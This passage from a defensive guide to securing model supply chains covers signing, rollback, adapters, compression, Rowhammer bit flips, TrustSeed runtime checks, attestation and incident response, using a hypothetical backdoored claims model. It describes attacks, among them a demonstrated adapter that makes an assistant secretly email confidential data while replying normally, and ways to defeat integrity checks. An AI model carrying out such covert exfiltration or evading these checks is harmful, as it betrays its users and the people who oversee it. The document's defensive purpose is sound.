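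Passing all eight checks would show that the insurer's release account signed these files and that they haven't changed since, but a backdoored model the insurer had unknowingly signed would pass too. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests adding signed claims about a model's properties, such as a test score. The insurer could record a clean scan this way, but the signature would show only who reported the result.

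### When nobody checks the signature

NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, but the customer has to check the signature separately. The instructions tell the customer to download the model again and verify that copy, so the check would not detect an alteration to the copy already on the serving computer. The customer also downloads the public certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service, so an attacker who controlled that service could try to replace the model, signature and certificate together. The customer would prevent this by using a certificate obtained earlier or from another source.

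Software faults can have the same effect as forgetting to check. Sigstore's release notes for version 1.0.1 describe a bug that made the command-line program report success even when verification had failed. An automated system that relied on that report would have put a model into service even if it had been altered.

The remedy is to make the serving system refuse any model that has not passed the check, and then to test that it does. The insurer could change one bit in a spare copy of the model every month and confirm that the loader rejects it. Red Hat's *Release Notes* announce the Model Validation Operator, a tool for companies that run models on Kubernetes, so these companies may not have to build the check themselves.

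Version 1.1.0 of the signing software has an option to ignore files that are in the model's folder but not in the manifest. This is useful when the extra files are harmless notes, but dangerous if the serving program also reads a template or adapter that someone has added.

### Stolen keys

An attacker with the insurer's signing key can sign a backdoored model, and the loader will accept it. The key is much harder to copy if it stays inside a hardware device that does the signing, and Sigstore's short-lived keys leave little to steal. But an attacker who takes over the release manager's account can get a new key through Sigstore. Requiring two people to approve each release, with a check that her account can't override, limits what that attacker can do.

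The public log helps the insurer discover the theft. If the loader accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the attacker has to leave a permanent entry there. To notice that entry, the insurer needs a program that monitors the log for signatures in its name and compares them with approved releases. Microsoft's version also protects the log's own signing key inside a TEE and gives each signer a receipt proving that the log contains the signature.

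Once the insurer confirms a theft, it should stop trusting the account or key for new releases. Rejecting every signature from the key would also take good models out of service. If the insurer knows when the theft happened, it can use the log's dates to keep releases signed before then. If it doesn't, it has to check each release against its approval records and sign the good ones again with a new key.

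### An old version with a valid signature

Suppose the insurer finds a backdoor in release 5 and replaces it with release 6. The signature on release 5 is still valid, because the files haven't changed since the insurer signed them. The storage administrator could put release 5 back, and a loader that checked only the signature would accept it.

The third check in the loader's list prevents this with a minimum release number. The administrator must not be able to lower that number, so the insurer should keep it on the key broker it runs itself. Storing the number beside the model offers no protection, because an administrator can restore an old copy of both. Microsoft says its log provides "freshness proofs", which let a customer verify that it has the latest version.

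This protection can hinder the response to an emergency. If release 6 starts making mistakes, the insurer may want to return to release 4, which was safe. It can do so by signing the old files again as release 7. The weights are unchanged, but the new signature records a decision to use them now.

### An unsigned adapter on a signed base

Red Hat demonstrated an attack of this kind with a half-billion-parameter model and a 35-megabyte adapter, trained in about six minutes on 270 examples. The model acted as an assistant in a drug laboratory, with a simulated email tool and invented data. Two of the four test prompts contained confidential research data. In both cases, the model with the adapter sent the data to an outside address and gave the user a normal reply. It behaved properly on the other two prompts, a public question and an ordinary request to email a colleague. Without the adapter,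 the model handled all four prompts normally.

The insurer should sign the combination of base model and adapter as one release, even if each part already has its own signature, because two approved parts can form a combination that nobody has tested. The loader should refuse any adapter sent to it after start-up. Red Hat also suggests watching the list of models a server offers, because an unexpected new name may be an adapter someone has just loaded.

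### Conversion and compression

Companies often change a model's format after training to make it run faster or use less memory. Storing each of the insurer's 8 billion weights in four bits instead of 16 would shrink the model from 16 to about 4 gigabytes. Every weight file would then have a new hash, so the original signature would no longer match, and an engineer with a deadline might turn off the signature check.

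A better order is to convert the model first, then test it and sign the result. CoSAI recommends a new signature whenever someone fine-tunes or compresses a model. The conversion program should verify the original, then produce a provenance record that links the old root hash to the new one and names the conversion software and settings. If the conversion always gives the same output, a second person can repeat it on another computer and compare hashes. This would reveal an edit that someone slipped in during compression.

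The insurer also has to repeat its behavioural tests and scans on the compressed version, because rounding 8 billion numbers can change a model's answers.

### Bit flips in memory

Even a perfect loader checks the model only once, at startup. The weights then stay in memory for days or months, and an attacker could change them there without altering any file. Someone who controls the serving computer can write to its memory directly unless a TEE prevents it. An attacker without that control can use a bit-flip attack, which changes the weights by disturbing the hardware.

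Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some rows of memory so often that charge leaks in a neighbouring row and flips a bit there. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit changes a weight of about 0.41 to about 1.4 × 10³⁸, which overwhelms every other number in the calculation.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that this kind of attack can work on a GPU. They flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, and one flip reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 1 per cent. NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit.

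An attack like this is better suited to breaking a model than to planting a backdoor. The insurer would soon notice a model that wrote nonsense. A hidden rule about one garage would require specific changes to particular weights, and an attacker using Rowhammer can't freely choose which bits will flip. Reloading the model from the signed files every night would remove any changes to the copy in memory, though this would briefly interrupt the service.

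### Checking a running model with TrustSeed

Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *TrustSeed*, describe a faster way to check a model that is already running than hashing all of its weights. They designed it for a company that installs the same model on many small devices, such as shop assistants' tablets, and keeps a correct copy on its own server. The check has four steps:

1. The server sends the device's TEE one random token and a secret random seed.
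2. The TEE uses the seed to choose some of the weights and change them slightly. The server makes the same changes to its own copy.
3. Both run the model once on the token. They hash the output of the last hidden layer together with the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers.
4. The server compares the two hashes, and the TEE reverses its changes.

Without the second step, an attacker could calculate the correct responses in advance from a clean copy of the model. The seed makes every round different. Changing about 700 weights altered roughly 30 per cent of the output's bits, even in the worst of 1,000 runs, and changing more weights had little further effect.

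The researchers first flipped random bits in RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium, two small language models. The check detected a single flipped bit in about 70 per cent of trials, and it detected tampering in every trial with seven flipped bits. The paper's claim that the check reliably detects "even single-bit alterations" is therefore too strong for random flips. If each round had an independent 70 per cent chance of catching a flip, three rounds would catch it about 97 per cent of the time. But a new token may miss the same weight for the same reason, so the true figure could be lower.

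TrustSeed detected every deliberate attack it was tested against. One attack flipped a single well-chosen bit in GPT-2 Medium and raised its perplexity from about 38 to 7 × 10⁴⁴. Another flipped three bits in RoBERTa and cut its accuracy from 94 to 50 per cent. Others planted backdoors with poisoned data, and one did so by editing 2 per cent of the weights in GPT-2 XL. The backdoors worked on every triggered input and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, so comparing the models' answers on normal inputs would probably have missed them.

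The check takes as long as one run of the model plus the time to change the weights and restore them. The table shows how many times longer hashing the whole model took.

| Hardware | RoBERTa | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, a small board | 11 | 7 | Not stated |
| Jetson AGX Orin, a larger board | 11.6 | Not stated | 30 |
| Desktop computer with an RTX 3090 GPU | 41 | Not stated | 127 |

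The insurer should be cautious about applying these results to its own model, which has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. The two hashes match only if the server and the device round every calculation in the same way, and different chips often round differently. Alsharkawy and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate. They also didn't test an edit to dormant neurons like the one Zeng and colleagues made. The effect of such an edit on one random token might disappear in rounding.

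TrustSeed also assumes that an attacker cannot prepare a false response in time. The researchers argue that intercepting the changed weights and applying the same changes to a clean copy would exceed the server's time limit, but they give no measurements. A provider with large, fast computers could keep a clean copy ready for the checks while using a backdoored one to answer the insurer's staff. TrustSeed is therefore more convincing for a company's own small devices than for a provider that the customer suspects.

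### Showing a user which model answered

The insurer's staff see only a recommendation on a screen. If the provider's website says that the answer came from the approved model, they still have only the provider's word for it. The insurer's claims software can get better evidence if the serving program runs inside a TEE:

1. The serving program completes the loader's checks and creates a new signing key inside the TEE. Its attestation report includes the model's root hash and the public half of the key.
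2. The claims software checks the report and finds the same root hash in the manifest that the insurer signed.
3. It sends a claim letter with a new random number.
4. The serving program signs a statement containing the hashes of the letter and the answer, the random number and the root hash.
5. The claims software verifies the signature before it shows the recommendation.

The provider can't substitute another model's answer, because only the attested program has the signing key, and the random number stops the provider from reusing an old answer. Signing a few short hashes adds very little time. However, a provider that can forge an attestation report can forge the rest of this evidence too.

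For a proprietary model, the developer would have to publish the root hash. Customers could then confirm that the same model was in use in June and in December, although they could not examine the weights. The root hash must also cover the system prompt if the provider sets one, because a new prompt can change the answers even when the weights stay the same.

### Responding to suspected tampering

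Suppose an assessor at the insurer notices that the model has recommended payment for every claim from Larkspur Garage. The insurer should stop using the model at once and send all claims to human assessors. The provider should save the serving computer's memory, logs and files before anyone restarts it. A restart would erase any bit flips or adapters that exist only in memory, and the evidence of them.

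The next step is to compare the saved files with the signed manifest. If a hash differs, somebody changed that file after approval, and comparing the weights with the signed original can show where. If all the hashes match, the files are the ones the insurer approved, but the model may still be compromised. The change could be in memory, in an adapter or in the serving program, or the garage rule could already have been in the model when the insurer signed it.

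The insurer should then add the bad release's root hash to the list of withdrawn models and raise the minimum release number. It should also cancel any signing account, storage password or hardware certificate that the attacker may have used to make the change. Every loader has to receive the new list, and a loader that can't reach it should not start.

Which version the insurer should restore depends on the cause. If the administrator replaced a file, the signed original is safe to use again once he has lost his access. If the contractor poisoned the training data, the signed original contains the backdoor, and so may every later release trained from it. The insurer must then restore a release from before the contractor's job, or remove the false claims and fine-tune the base model again. If the base model itself was poisoned, the insurer would need a different supplier or an earlier version.

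The insurer also needs to recheck past decisions. It can run every claim since the bad release through the restored model and send assessors the cases where the two recommendations differ. This could reveal the garage rule even if nobody had noticed the trigger, because the attacker's real claim letters contain it.

Finally, the insurer has to find every model that came from the bad checkpoint. It searches its provenance records for jobs that used the checkpoint's root hash as an input, then for jobs that used those jobs' outputs, and so on until it finds no more. The search might turn up a compressed copy on staff laptops, next year's claims model and an adapter for a different department. It should also include models trained on the bad model's answers, because their training data could contain its recommendations to pay Larkspur Garage even if they share none of its weights. The search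 will miss unrecorded copies, so the insurer also has to ask each team which models it runs and check those models' files against the bad release.
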